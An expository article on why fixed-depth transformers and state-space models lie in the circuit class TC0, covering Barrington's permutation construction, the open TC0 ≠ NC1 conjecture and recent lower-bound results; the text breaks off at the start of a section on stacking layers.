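# Circuit-complexity limits of fixed-depth transformers and state-space models

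## Optimal prediction under a limit on computation, and the circuit classes that measure it

Circuit complexity is the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the number and kinds of gates a circuit needs to solve them, and by how long a chain of gates lies between input and output. Researchers now use it to work out what neural networks can compute. Most of that work concerns the transformer, the network design inside essentially all large language models, but a growing part concerns recurrent designs such as Mamba, a state-space model. The best-known result is that, given realistic limits on numerical precision, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute only functions in a small class called TC0, and widening the layers does not change this. The same limit applies to Mamba.

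A common account of why larger language models work better is that training on next-token prediction drives a network, as it grows, toward the best possible predictor of its data. The ceiling matters to this account because the network can reach that predictor only if the predictor is a function the network can compute.

### The target of next-token prediction

A language model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Training penalises it by the log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. A probability of 1/2 on the right token costs one bit, a probability of 1/8 costs three bits, and certainty costs nothing. Write P for the source of the data and Q for the predictor. Then

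expected loss of Q = H(P) + D(P ‖ Q).

The entropy H(P) measures how unpredictable the source itself is. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P ‖ Q) measures how far the predictor's probabilities are from the true ones, and is zero only when the two agree and positive otherwise. *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) includes a proof that the cross-entropy loss in next-token training is the sum of these two terms. Since the choice of network doesn't affect H(P), training can lower the loss only by reducing the divergence. The Bayes-optimal predictor, which has no limit on computation, brings the divergence to zero by outputting the source's true conditional probabilities.

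Suppose each sequence comes from a coin that lands heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8, and both coins are equally likely at the start. After one head, the probability that it is the 0.8 coin rises to 0.8, so the forecast for a second head is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. This forecast is called optimal because no predictor that sees only the tosses does better on average.

Feder and Urbanke (*Learning Source Structure*, 2026) trained small transformers on this coin and on harder sources, and measured in bits how close they came to the exact Bayesian forecast. On sequences from the two coins, a model trained only on those two biases lost 2.293 bits less over 256 tosses than a model trained on every possible bias. The corresponding exact Bayesian forecasts differ by 2.290 bits. In a harder source, each token label stood for a hidden pair of symbols, and the labelling changed from one sequence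 to the next. After 1,024 tokens, the excess loss over a predictor that knew the sequence's parameters was 0.038 bits per token for the Bayesian forecast, between 0.13 and 0.14 for two-layer transformers, and about 0.040 for eight-layer transformers.

That is good evidence for convergence, but the eight-layer models also had more training, so the comparison does not isolate depth, and no model had more than 26 million parameters. Feder and Urbanke attribute the success to the form of the forecast. For their sources, the forecast depends on the text only through statistics such as counts. A transformer can gather these statistics, and a fixed rule then turns them into probabilities. They add that a transformer's context, width, depth and training all limit how closely it can approximate the forecast.

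Optimal prediction is infeasible for some other sources, such as one that prints a chess position and then the result under perfect play (win, loss or draw). The position determines the result, so the Bayes-optimal predictor always puts probability 1 on the correct word. Finding that word would require a search far too long for any computer. The minimum of the divergence in the formula above is still zero, but no physical predictor attains it.

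### The best program for a given machine

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian addressed the same difficulty for agents in general in their 1995 paper *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. They started from the classical idea of perfect rationality. An agent function f maps everything the agent has perceived so far to an action, and V(f, E) is the expected utility of f in a set of environments E. The perfectly rational agent has the function that maximises V over all possible functions. Russell and Subramanian object that this definition leaves out the machine that must run the agent, and that no real program implements this function in any non-trivial environment. For example, a chess program that searched every line to the end of the game would find the right move, but its clock would run out first.

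Russell and Subramanian address this by taking the maximum over a smaller set. For a machine M, they define Feasible(M) as the set of agent functions that programs running on M can produce, with each action arriving when it is due. A bounded-optimal program is one that maximises V among the programs M can run. Every machine with finite memory has at least one, because only finitely many programs fit in it. For example, at least one program has the best expected score for chess under tournament rules on an eight-megabyte personal computer, though Russell and Subramanian do not identify it.

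The best program changes with the machine, even when the environment and the utility stay the same. One of their examples has three decision procedures, with qualities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and running times of 2, 5 and 7 seconds. If the answer is due after six seconds, the best program under their theorem for fixed deadlines runs only the second procedure. On a machine twice as fast, the third procedure finishes in 3.5 seconds and becomes the better choice.

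To carry this over to prediction, one replaces utility by log loss and the machine by a family of predictors. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) contains a definition of this kind: given a set of models that an agent may use, it takes the smallest expected log loss that any model in the set achieves. For neural networks it helps to make the resources explicit. Let F be a family such as "transformers", let n be the length of the input, and let s stand for the limits on size, depth and numerical precision. Write F(s, n) for the predictors that the family can implement on n tokens within those limits. Then

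L*(F, s, n) is the lowest expected log loss that any predictor Q in F(s, n) achieves on the token that follows n tokens drawn from the source.

The bounded optimum is the predictor that attains this minimum. With finitely many parameters of finitely many bits there are only finitely many candidates, so at least one attains it, and there may be ties. The shortfall of a trained network then splits in two:

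loss of the trained network − H = (loss of the trained network − L*) + (L* − H),

where H is the entropy of the next token given the n tokens before it. Better data, longer training or a better optimiser can shrink the first bracket. Nothing done in training touches the second, which depends only on the source and on what the architecture can express.

As s grows, the set F(s, n) also grows, so L* either falls or stays the same. The limit object of a family is what its bounded optima approach as a stated resource grows, such as width, depth, precision or context length. The claim about scaling is therefore that the limit object is the same as the Bayes-optimal predictor.

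Russell and Subramanian's machines have limited time. A transformer has a slightly different limit, on the number of steps it can perform one after another, because its layers run in sequence while the operations within each layer run in parallel. Circuits are the standard way to measure the number of sequential steps.

### Circuits, and families of circuits

A Boolean circuit takes n input bits and, in the simplest case, outputs one bit. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, define it as a directed graph without cycles whose nodes are AND, OR, NOT and, in some circuits, majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the largest number of gates that any signal passes through on its way to the output, which is also the circuit's running time if all gates at the same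 level work at once. A gate's fan-in is the number of wires that enter it.

A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem about strings of every length needs a family of circuits, one for each input length n. Circuit complexity classes restrict how size and depth may grow with n. They usually require size to be polynomial, meaning below some fixed power of n.

Without a further condition, a circuit family can solve problems that no algorithm can. For example, the circuit for length n could ignore its input and output 1 exactly when the nth computer program eventually halts. Each circuit computes only a constant, but together they decide which programs halt. A uniform family excludes this by requiring that one simple algorithm can generate the circuits for all lengths. The usual strict version, DLOGTIME uniformity, requires a machine to answer questions about the wiring, such as whether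 one gate feeds another, in logarithmic time. *Applicative theories can count* (2026) gives the definition in detail.

Researchers and readers disagree about whether uniform or nonuniform circuits better describe a neural network. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, argued in *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits*, a 2025 post on the blog Computational Complexity, that trained weights are the nonuniform part, because a long offline process produces them and each larger model gets a new set. A reader of the blog objected that nonuniform circuits allow separate advice for every input length, whereas a trained model uses the same finite information for all lengths. The objection seems right for a single model, which applies the same weights to ten tokens and to ten thousand. Fortnow's argument fits a of series of retrained models better.

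### Three classes

AC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve using NOT gates and AND and OR gates of any fan-in. One example is checking whether an n-bit string contains a 1, which a single OR gate over all the bits does at depth one for every n.

TC0 is defined like AC0, but with majority gates added. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its input bits are 1, so a TC0 circuit can compute majority with one gate. No AC0 circuit family can compute it, a result proved unconditionally in the 1980s. A majority gate is a special case of a threshold gate, which adds up its weighted inputs and outputs 1 when the sum reaches a set value. An artificial neuron does nearly the same thing, which is why *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) introduces threshold circuits as a discrete analogue of neural networks.

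NC1 circuits have gates with at most two inputs, but their depth may grow in proportion to the logarithm of n. A typical problem in NC1 is Boolean formula evaluation, which takes a formula such as ((1 AND 0) OR (NOT 0)) AND 1 as a string and outputs its value, here 1. A formula of length n can have brackets nested almost n deep, so working from the inside out could take about n steps. Samuel Buss proved in 1987 that logarithmic depth is enough. The basic method is to cut the formula near its middle and evaluate the inner piece while another part of the circuit evaluates the outer piece twice, once for each possible value of the inner piece. A last gate then selects the right result.

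AC0 lies inside TC0, and TC0 lies inside NC1. The second inclusion is less obvious because NC1 circuits have no majority gates, but they can count using two-input gates. A small circuit of fixed depth turns three numbers into two with the same sum, so each round removes about a third of the numbers. After a logarithmic number of rounds, two numbers are left, and one ordinary addition gives the count. Complexity theorists conjecture, but have not proved, that NC1 is strictly larger than TC0.

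### Parity and the use of counting

Parity is the function that tests whether the number of 1s in a string is odd. It is simple to define but hard to compute with a shallow circuit of AND and OR gates, because flipping any single bit flips the answer. The most direct shallow circuit has one AND gate for each string with an odd number of 1s and an OR gate over all of them. For n bits, that takes 2ⁿ⁻¹ AND gates, or about 6 × 10²⁹ for a hundred bits. Other constant-depth circuits use fewer gates, but the number still grows faster than any polynomial in n, so parity lies outside AC0.

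Threshold gates make it easy to check whether the number of 1s in an input is odd. For a hundred bits, the circuit uses a hundred threshold gates to test whether the input has at least one 1, at least two, and so on up to a hundred. The input has exactly three 1s when the "at least three" gate outputs 1 and the "at least four" gate outputs 0, so one NOT and one AND detect that case. The circuit does the same for every odd number up to 99 and combines the fifty results with an OR. It has 201 gates and depth four. For longer inputs, the size grows in proportion to the number of bits n, while the depth stays at four.

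A balanced binary tree of two-input gates also computes parity. The first level takes the parity of each pair of neighbouring bits, and each later level does the same with the results of the level before, so 1,024 bits need ten levels. *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (2026) contains this construction and a computer-checked proof that it is correct.

### Following five cups

Parity is also the simplest case of state tracking, which means computing a system's current state from the sequence of updates applied to it. In parity, each 1 in the string flips a light switch. The order of the bits doesn't affect the result, though in most systems the order of updates matters a great deal.

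Five cups start in the order A B C D E, and a list of swaps rearranges them. Swapping positions 1 and 2 gives B A C D E. Swapping positions 2 and 3 then gives B C A D E, and swapping positions 1 and 5 gives E C A D B. If the first two swaps had come in the opposite order, the row after them would have been C A B D E instead of B C A D E. Counting how often each swap occurs is therefore not enough to find the final order, although threshold gates can compute parity efficiently by this kind of counting.

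Five cups have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 arrangements. Each swap is a permutation, a rule for rearranging five objects, and carrying out the list means composing these permutations in order. The 120 permutations of five objects, under composition, form the group S5. The word problem of a group is to compute the product of a given sequence of its elements. Following the cups is the word problem of S5 with only swaps allowed in the sequence. This restriction hardly matters, because every permutation in S5 is a product of at most four swaps.

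One way to solve it is to keep the current row in memory and apply the swaps one at a time, which takes n steps for n swaps. Another is to compose neighbouring swaps in pairs, then neighbouring results, and so on up a binary tree. A thousand swaps then need ten rounds, and each composition is a lookup of fixed size, so the problem is in NC1. David Barrington proved in 1989 that it is among the hardest problems in NC1, and *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) cites this result in connection with fixed-depth transformers.

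The cups can also define a distribution over text, in which each document lists n random swaps and then names the cup in position 3. The swaps are unpredictable, so every predictor has the same expected loss on them. The last token is determined by the preceding tokens, so the Bayes-optimal predictor has zero loss on it. A predictor that cannot track the cups has to spread its probability over several letters, so its expected loss on that token, measured in bits, is positive.

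### What a transformer layer and a recurrent layer compute

A transformer holds one vector for each token, and each layer updates all of these vectors at once. The layer begins with a step called attention, which multiplies the vector at each position i by three learned matrices to get a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. In the notation of Kolaitis and Sengupta, the score of position j for position i is qᵢ·kⱼ/√d, where d is the number of entries in a key. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The layer then averages the values vⱼ using these weights, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds it to the vector at i. In a language model, the average covers only the current and earlier positions. After attention, a small feed-forward network, the same at every position, transforms each vector separately. Information therefore moves between positions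 only through the weighted averages, and the number of sequential averaging steps equals the number of layers, regardless of the text's length.

A recurrent layer reads the tokens in order and updates a hidden state of fixed size after each one. State-space models use the linear update hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜ, where hₜ is the hidden state after token t, the transition matrix Aₜ multiplies the old state, and bₜ adds input from the new token. To track cup A, h can have five entries, with a 1 at the cup's position and zeros elsewhere, and Aₜ can be the 5 × 5 matrix that exchanges two of the entries, so that each swap is one multiplication. Because matrix products can be grouped in any way, a computer can also combine the updates in a tree, as with the pairs of swaps, which makes these layers fast to train. Actual models restrict the choice of Aₜ for speed, and how much the layer can track depends on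 that restriction.

### Growing inputs

Each of these classes describes how size and depth grow with n, and none constrains a circuit at any single length. For a fixed n, a shallow circuit that lists every accepted input can compute any function, at exponential size. A theorem that places transformers in TC0 therefore describes what happens as inputs grow without bound while the number of layers stays fixed. Real context windows are finite. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example, and a binary tree over that many swaps has 18 levels. A reader asked Fortnow why constant depth should be the right model when each new model seems to have more layers than the last. Fortnow granted that asymptotic statements are hard to match with real systems, and remarked that even a shallow network now has hundreds of layers.

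## Composing permutations: the test problem and the unproved conjecture behind it

Showing that TC0 limits a network in practice requires a concrete task that TC0 circuits cannot do. The usual choice is the word problem of S5, which amounts to tracking five cups through a list of rearrangements. It is used because Barrington proved in 1989 that every problem in NC1 can be rewritten as a question about where the cups end up, even problems that seem unrelated to permutations.

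### Turning a formula into a list of permutations

Barrington's construction turns a Boolean formula into a fixed list of instructions. Each instruction names one input bit and two permutations of five objects, and contributes the first permutation if the bit is 1 and the second if it is 0. Any input therefore produces a sequence of permutations. If the formula is true for that input, the product of the sequence is a chosen permutation c, called the signal, which is always a five-cycle: it moves all five objects round a single loop. If the formula is false, the product is the identity, which leaves every object where it was.

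For a formula that is a single input bit, one instruction is enough. It gives c if the bit is 1 and the identity if it is 0. For NOT F, we take a list for F whose signal is the inverse c⁻¹ and apply c at the end. If F is true, c⁻¹ and c cancel to the identity, and if F is false, only c remains. We can merge the extra c into the last instruction, so the list gets no longer.

AND is the hard case because there is no obvious way to make a product of permutations depend on two conditions both being true. Barrington uses two five-cycles, a and b, and runs four lists in a row: F with signal a, G with signal b, F with signal a⁻¹, and G with signal b⁻¹. If F is false, its two lists do nothing, and b cancels against b⁻¹. If G is false, a cancels against a⁻¹. The product is a b a⁻¹ b⁻¹, the commutator of a and b, only when both are true. The commutator must also be a five-cycle to serve as the signal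 of the next gate up.

Two suitable cycles are a = (1 2 3 4 5) and b = (1 3 5 4 2). Cycle a moves the cup in position 1 to position 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 1. Cycle b moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2 and 2 to 1. The table shows each cup's position after each of the four steps.

| Start | After a | After b | After a⁻¹ | After b⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
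| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

From the first column to the last, 1 goes to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 4 and 4 back to 1, so the commutator is the five-cycle (1 3 2 5 4).

For the formula "x AND y" the list has only these four instructions. If the cups start in the order A B C D E and both bits are 1, cup A ends in position 3. Otherwise every cup ends where it started, so position 3 holds C. A model that correctly predicts the cup in position 3 has therefore evaluated the formula.

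If a gate needs a different signal from the one its list produces, relabelling the positions can turn that five-cycle into any other. This takes one fixed permutation before the list and its inverse after it, and both can be merged into existing instructions. OR can be built from AND and NOT, since F OR G is the same as NOT ((NOT F) AND (NOT G)).

Each AND or OR gate makes the list at most four times as long, so a formula of depth D needs at most 4ᴰ instructions. Copying each gate that feeds several others turns an NC1 circuit into a formula of the same depth. That depth is at most k log₂ n for some constant k, so the list has at most n²ᵏ instructions, which is polynomial in n.

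### Why the construction needs five objects

In a commutative group, a b a⁻¹ b⁻¹ is always the identity, so the AND gate gives the same output whatever its inputs. In a solvable group, this failure occurs after a fixed number of nested gates. The commutators of a group generate a subgroup, the commutators of that subgroup generate another, and so on. Starting from S4, the sizes of these groups are 24, 12, 4 and 1. Each nested AND gate moves the output one step down this chain, so after three levels the product is the identity whether the formula is true or false. Starting from S5, the size falls from 120 to 60 and stays there. The remaining 60 elements are the even permutations, A5, which include all the five-cycles, so the word problem of A5 is as hard as that of S5.

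There are shallow circuits for solvable groups, which the failure of one trick doesn't by itself prove. With three cups, every rearrangement is a rotation of the row, possibly followed by a flip that reverses the row. A flip reverses the direction of every later rotation. A circuit can therefore count the flips before each item in the list, give the item's rotation a plus sign if the count is even and a minus sign if it is odd, and add the signed rotations modulo 3. Threshold gates can do the counting and the addition at fixed depth, however long the list is. Four cups (the group S4) take a few more stages of the same kind. For five cups, nobody knows a way to break the task into a fixed number of counts.

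### What follows if TC0 contains the word problem

A problem is NC1-complete if it lies in NC1 and every problem in NC1 can be rewritten as an instance of it by a very simple procedure. The word problem of S5 meets both conditions. It is in NC1 because a circuit can compose the permutations in a binary tree. Barrington's rewriting procedure is very simple because each permutation in the sequence depends on a single input bit.

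If some family of TC0 circuits solved the word problem, putting the rewriting in front of these circuits would give a circuit family of constant depth and polynomial size for any problem in NC1. TC0 would then contain NC1, and since NC1 contains TC0, the two classes would be equal. So if the classes differ, no TC0 circuit family can solve the word problem for lists of every length.

So a theorem placing an architecture in TC0 rules out tracking the five cups only if the conjecture TC0 ≠ NC1 is true. Researchers have proved some narrower limits on transformers without relying on a conjecture. Completeness also concerns only the hardest lists, so it doesn't show how hard random lists are.

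### How far the conjecture is from a proof

As of early December 2026, no one is known to have proved or refuted TC0 ≠ NC1. *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online catalogue of open problems last checked in August 2026, treats the separation as open. Far weaker statements are open too. Chen, Tal and Wang (2026), in *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits*, list whether NEXP lies outside TC0 as a "big open problem". NEXP contains every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time, and is believed to be vastly larger than NC1. They also believe that TC0 doesn't even contain P, the problems solvable in polynomial time.

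This question is open only for nonuniform circuits. An algorithm can write down and evaluate a uniform TC0 circuit in polynomial time, and a classical theorem shows that exponential time solves strictly more problems than polynomial time, so some problems solvable in exponential time have no uniform TC0 circuits. The same argument can't separate uniform TC0 from uniform NC1, because uniform NC1 circuits can also be evaluated in polynomial time. Whether those two classes differ is also open, but assuming that they do is weaker than assuming that the nonuniform classes differ, and it is enough when a model is bounded by uniform circuits.

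Part of the difficulty is the natural-proofs barrier, which Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich described in the 1990s. Many lower-bound proofs use a property that hard functions have and easy functions lack. To prove that AC0 cannot compute parity, for example, one fixes most of the input bits at random. A function with small AC0 circuits then usually becomes constant, while parity still depends on every free bit. Most random functions also remain non-constant, and a computer can check whether a function does so fairly quickly from a table of its values. Razborov and Rudich call a proof natural when its property is common among random functions and quick to check from the table.

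Naor and Reingold constructed functions in TC0 that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. A natural proof against TC0 would supply such a test, because the property it uses would hold for many random functions but for no function in TC0. If the Naor–Reingold functions are secure, no natural proof can show that a problem needs more than polynomially many gates in TC0, so a proof of TC0 ≠ NC1 must use a property that is rare or hard to check. For this to hold, the functions must withstand very long attacks, because a function's table has 2ⁿ entries for n input bits.

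### A slightly stronger bound would be enough

One known lower bound for threshold circuits, which counts wires instead of gates, looks close to what is needed. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks proved in 1997 that a threshold circuit of depth d needs about n^(1 + c⁻ᵈ) wires to compute parity, with c ≈ 2.41. At depth 5 that is n^1.012, barely more than one wire per input bit. Chen and Tell proved in 2019 that TC0 ≠ NC1 would follow if a bound of the same form held for an NC1-complete problem for every c above 1 and all large enough depths.

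Such a weak bound could be so powerful because a long list of permutations can be composed in blocks. Suppose that constant-depth circuits could compose m permutations using m³ wires. We can divide a list of n permutations into blocks of m and use one circuit to replace each block with its product. This uses (n/m) × m³ = n × m² wires and leaves n/m permutations. With m = n^0.05, the first round uses n^1.1 wires, and twenty such rounds reduce the whole list to one permutation. The resulting circuit is twenty times as deep, but its depth is still constant. The same method could reduce any polynomial-size solution to just over n wires, so a proof that n^1.1 wires are never enough at any constant depth would rule out all such solutions. According to *TC0 wires*, Allender and Koucký had already used this type of self-reduction in 2010 for evaluating Boolean formulas.

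Using larger blocks in later rounds makes the slimming faster. Fewer permutations remain after the first round, so the same number of wires can handle larger blocks, and six rounds are enough instead of twenty. With n^1.01 wires, twelve rounds are enough instead of two hundred. Each extra round shrinks the exponent's excess over 1 by a constant factor, which gives a bound of the form n^(1 + c⁻ᵈ). If TC0 equalled NC1, the word problem would have circuits within such a bound for some c above 1. Chen and Tell's condition is that no such c exists.

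The remaining gap is between c = 2.41 and values of c arbitrarily close to 1. At depth 20, c = 1.1 would give n^1.15, while c = 2.41 gives an exponent only about 0.00000002 above 1. The proof would also need a hard function other than parity, which is in TC0 and has circuits with wire counts of the same form. *TC0 wires* records no published improvement on 2.41 for parity or for any NC1-complete function. The natural-proofs barrier may be less of an obstacle on this route, because the step from a weak bound to a strong one relies on dividing the problem into smaller instances of itself, and random functions have no such structure.

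### Progress at depth two

Chen, Tal and Wang instead used Ryan Williams's algorithmic method, which derives lower bounds from algorithms. Suppose an algorithm can estimate what fraction of inputs make any given circuit from a suitable class output 1, somewhat faster than by trying all 2ⁿ inputs. Williams showed that some problem of high complexity then lies outside that class. This result also applies to threshold circuits, but no such algorithm is known for TC0 as a whole.

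For depth two, Chen and colleagues found such an algorithm for circuits with up to n^(2.5−ε) gates, for any ε above 0. This implies that some function in Eᴺᴾ, the class of problems solvable in exponential time with an oracle for NP problems, has no depth-two threshold circuits of that size. The previous record, n^(2−ε), had stood since 2016.

The improved algorithm first fixes all but k of the n input bits at random. A majority gate that reads all n bits stays undecided only if the numbers of fixed 1s and fixed 0s differ by at most k. The difference is typically around √n, so the chance of this is roughly k/√n. With 10,000 bits and 10 left free, about nine gates in ten become constant. Most of the restricted circuits are therefore small enough for the older method, which replaces part of the circuit with a polynomial. But each way of fixing the bits leaves a different circuit. Chen and colleagues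 showed that a comparatively short list of polynomials covers nearly all of these circuits, so the algorithm can process each polynomial once and look up the answers.

This result is a real advance but falls far short of the conjecture, which covers every constant depth and every polynomial size. The hard function in this result also comes from a class far above NC1, so extending the method to all constant depths would still not separate TC0 from NC1.

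### The refuted and proved conjectures of 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis, an assumption behind many hardness results. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of conditions, each an OR of three variables or their negations. According to the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above 0, where n is the number of variables. The new algorithm runs in about 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)) steps, as Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

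That is below 2^(cn) for every c > 0 once n is large enough, but n may have to be enormous. With base-2 logarithms and the constant factor left out, the exponent is still about 0.66n when n is 2¹⁰⁰. The result bounds the total number of steps for 3-SAT, which is believed to lie outside P. TC0 and NC1 contain much easier problems, and their definitions differ in how many sequential steps they allow. A faster algorithm for 3-SAT is therefore compatible with the two classes being equal or different.

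Williams's method doesn't connect the two, even though it turns fast satisfiability algorithms into circuit lower bounds, because translating a circuit into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The translation takes roughly one new variable per wire, so a circuit with n inputs and n² wires becomes a formula with about n² variables. The new algorithm then takes far longer than trying all 2ⁿ inputs. Fortnow gives the same reason why the algorithm doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem.

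The refutation does matter as evidence about conjectures. Bill Gasarch gave the usual reasons for believing them in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post mostly written two years earlier for Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Fortnow. One reason is that many people have looked for a fast algorithm and failed. For P ≠ NP, Gasarch is more convinced by the fact that a fast algorithm for any one NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for all of them. He regretted that no comparable theorem supported the conjectured difficulty of 3SUM, which asks whether three numbers in a list add up to zero, and that conjecture has since been refuted too.

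Barrington's theorem is such a theorem for the conjecture that TC0 ≠ NC1. A constant-depth circuit family for the cups problem would yield constant-depth circuits for every computation of logarithmic depth, whereas the new 3-SAT algorithm speeds up 3-SAT but not most of NP. This makes the conjecture safer than the exponential-time hypothesis was, but it could still be false. Barrington's theorem itself overturned the 1980s expectation that programs with a fixed amount of memory could not compute majority at any reasonable length.

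On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a kind of lower bound that complexity theorists had sought since the 1970s. The result concerns algebraic circuits, which compute polynomials using addition and multiplication. The permanent of a matrix is the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and each column. The determinant has the same terms, some with minus signs, but small circuits can compute it. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent of an n × n matrix needs algebraic circuits of size at least 2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3))), which grows faster than any polynomial in n. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that OpenAI's proof has 5/4 instead of 4/3.

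Algebraic circuits may be much weaker than Boolean ones, so a bound proved for algebraic circuits may not hold for Boolean ones. Fortnow gives an example of the difference in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Deciding whether a depth-two Boolean circuit ever outputs 1 is NP-complete, but a fast randomised algorithm can test whether an algebraic circuit computes anything other than zero. Fortnow also gives the Boolean statement that would correspond to VP ≠ VNP, which is that polynomial-size circuits of depth O((log n)²) cannot count the solutions of NP problems. Proving that statement would still leave open whether TC0 and NC1 differ, because both lie inside the class of circuits with that depth. A proof of P ≠ NP would also leave this open.

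The following day, OpenAI proved that multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, but this proof too covers only arithmetic circuits. Gasarch notes in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that nobody has proved the bound for Boolean circuits, though it probably holds for them too. OpenAI's paper does contain one bound that extends to Boolean circuits, for element distinctness, the problem of checking that no word in a list occurs twice. The proof-checking project Go Check Yourself derived the Boolean version in the proof checker Lean. Its report, *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), shows that for N input bits, circuits of two-input gates need on the order of N(log N)^η gates, for some η above 0. However, a shallow circuit can compare all pairs of words at once,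 so element distinctness lies in AC0, and no lower bound on it can separate TC0 from a larger class.

These results have changed expectations about what can be proved more than they have changed the evidence on TC0. Scott Aaronson thinks the VP ≠ VNP proofs escape the natural-proofs barrier because they end in a diagonalization, an argument that constructs an object that differs from every item on a list. His confidence in P ≠ NP fell from 97% to 95% after the October refutation and rose back up to 96% after the November proofs. A day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he wrote that a proof of P ≠ NP now felt near. But Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine", because he sees no good approaches.

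Neither of them was writing about TC0 and NC1. Separating those two classes is a much smaller target, and Chen and Tell have stated a concrete condition that would be sufficient. A proof that the classes differ would make the limit on tracking the cups unconditional for every architecture inside TC0. If the classes are equal, membership in TC0 would no longer rule out tracking the cups, and researchers would have to look for limits specific to each architecture.

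## Transformers with a fixed number of layers

A transformer only adds, multiplies, divides, exponentiates and compares numbers. Each of these operations has a threshold circuit whose depth does not grow with the length of the text. A network with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed number of these operations in sequence, so it also has a circuit of fixed depth and lies in TC0. Chiang (2024) gave a very general version of this proof in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, which allows numbers with far more digits than any computer uses.

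### The arithmetic of one layer

The vector xᵢ at position i starts as the sum of one vector for the token and one for the position. In each layer, an attention head combines its queries qᵢ, keys kᵢ and values vᵢ in three steps:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + exp(sᵢ₂) + … + exp(sᵢₙ))

yᵢ = W(αᵢ₁v₁ + αᵢ₂v₂ + … + αᵢₙvₙ)

Here d is the number of entries in a key and W is a learned matrix. In a language model, both sums stop at position i. The feed-forward network then computes W₂ max(0, W₁x + b₁) + b₂, taking the maximum entry by entry. Most transformers also normalise each vector by subtracting the mean of its entries, dividing by √(variance + c) for a small constant c, and then rescaling and shifting the result by learned amounts.

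A text of n tokens has n² scores, but no score depends on another in the same layer, so a circuit can compute them all in parallel. Only the two sums in the attention step get longer as the text grows. The proof therefore needs a way to add n numbers in a constant number of steps.

### Adding and multiplying at constant depth

To add 1,000 binary numbers, a circuit can split each number into blocks of ten bits. Each block has a value of at most 1,023, so the 1,000 blocks in one position add up to at most 1,023,000, which fits in twenty bits. Threshold gates can find this total directly, using a separate gate to test it against each possible value. Each gate receives every bit in these blocks as many times as the bit's place value within its block, from once for the lowest bit to 512 times for the highest.

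Each total takes up two blocks, so the totals for the even-numbered blocks don't overlap, and side by side they form one long number. The totals for the odd-numbered blocks form another, which leaves only two numbers to add. AND and OR gates can do that at constant depth, because a carry reaches a position exactly when some lower position generates one and every position in between passes it on. For n numbers, the blocks have about log₂ n bits and each gate needs fewer than 2n² wires, but the number of stages stays the same.

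The schoolbook method multiplies two numbers by adding shifted copies of one of them, so multiplication reduces to the same kind of sum. A dot product is a set of multiplications followed by another sum.

A product of n numbers is harder, since multiplying them in pairs would take a logarithmic number of rounds. Hesse, Allender and Barrington gave uniform constant-depth circuits for it in 2002. The main idea is to use remainders after division by small primes, where numbers can be multiplied by adding exponents. For example, 2, 6 and 5 are equivalent to 3², 3³ and 3⁵ modulo 7, so their product is equivalent to 3¹⁰, which leaves remainder 4. The remainders for enough primes determine the full product, though recovering its binary digits with a uniform circuit took considerable work.

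### Division, exponentials and rounding

A circuit can divide by computing products. It first shifts the binary point of the divisor b so that b lies between 1/2 and 1. Then 1/b = 1 + (1 − b) + (1 − b)² + …, where each term is at most half the one before. For b = 0.8, the first four terms give 1.248, and the true value is 1.25. The circuit computes all the powers in parallel and adds them, and about p terms give p correct bits.

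To compute exp(x), Chiang writes x as k log 2 + r, with k a whole number and r between 0 and log 2, so that exp(x) = 2ᵏ exp(r). Multiplying by 2ᵏ only shifts the binary point, and a short power series gives exp(r). For x = 5, k is 7 and r is about 0.148. The sum of the first four terms of the series, multiplied by 128, is 148.41, which matches the true value to two decimal places. Another series gives the square root in the normalisation step, and a comparison gives the maximum in the feed-forward network.

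Computers store such numbers in floating-point form, as m × 2ᵉ, and must give them a common exponent before adding them. If m and e have a number of bits proportional to log n, the aligned numbers have only polynomially many bits, and the block method works. Chiang's proof allows polynomially many bits in the exponent, so the aligned numbers could be exponentially long. The circuit instead sorts the numbers into groups of similar magnitude and adds each group exactly. Only the two largest group totals can affect the rounded answer.

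### Stacking the layers

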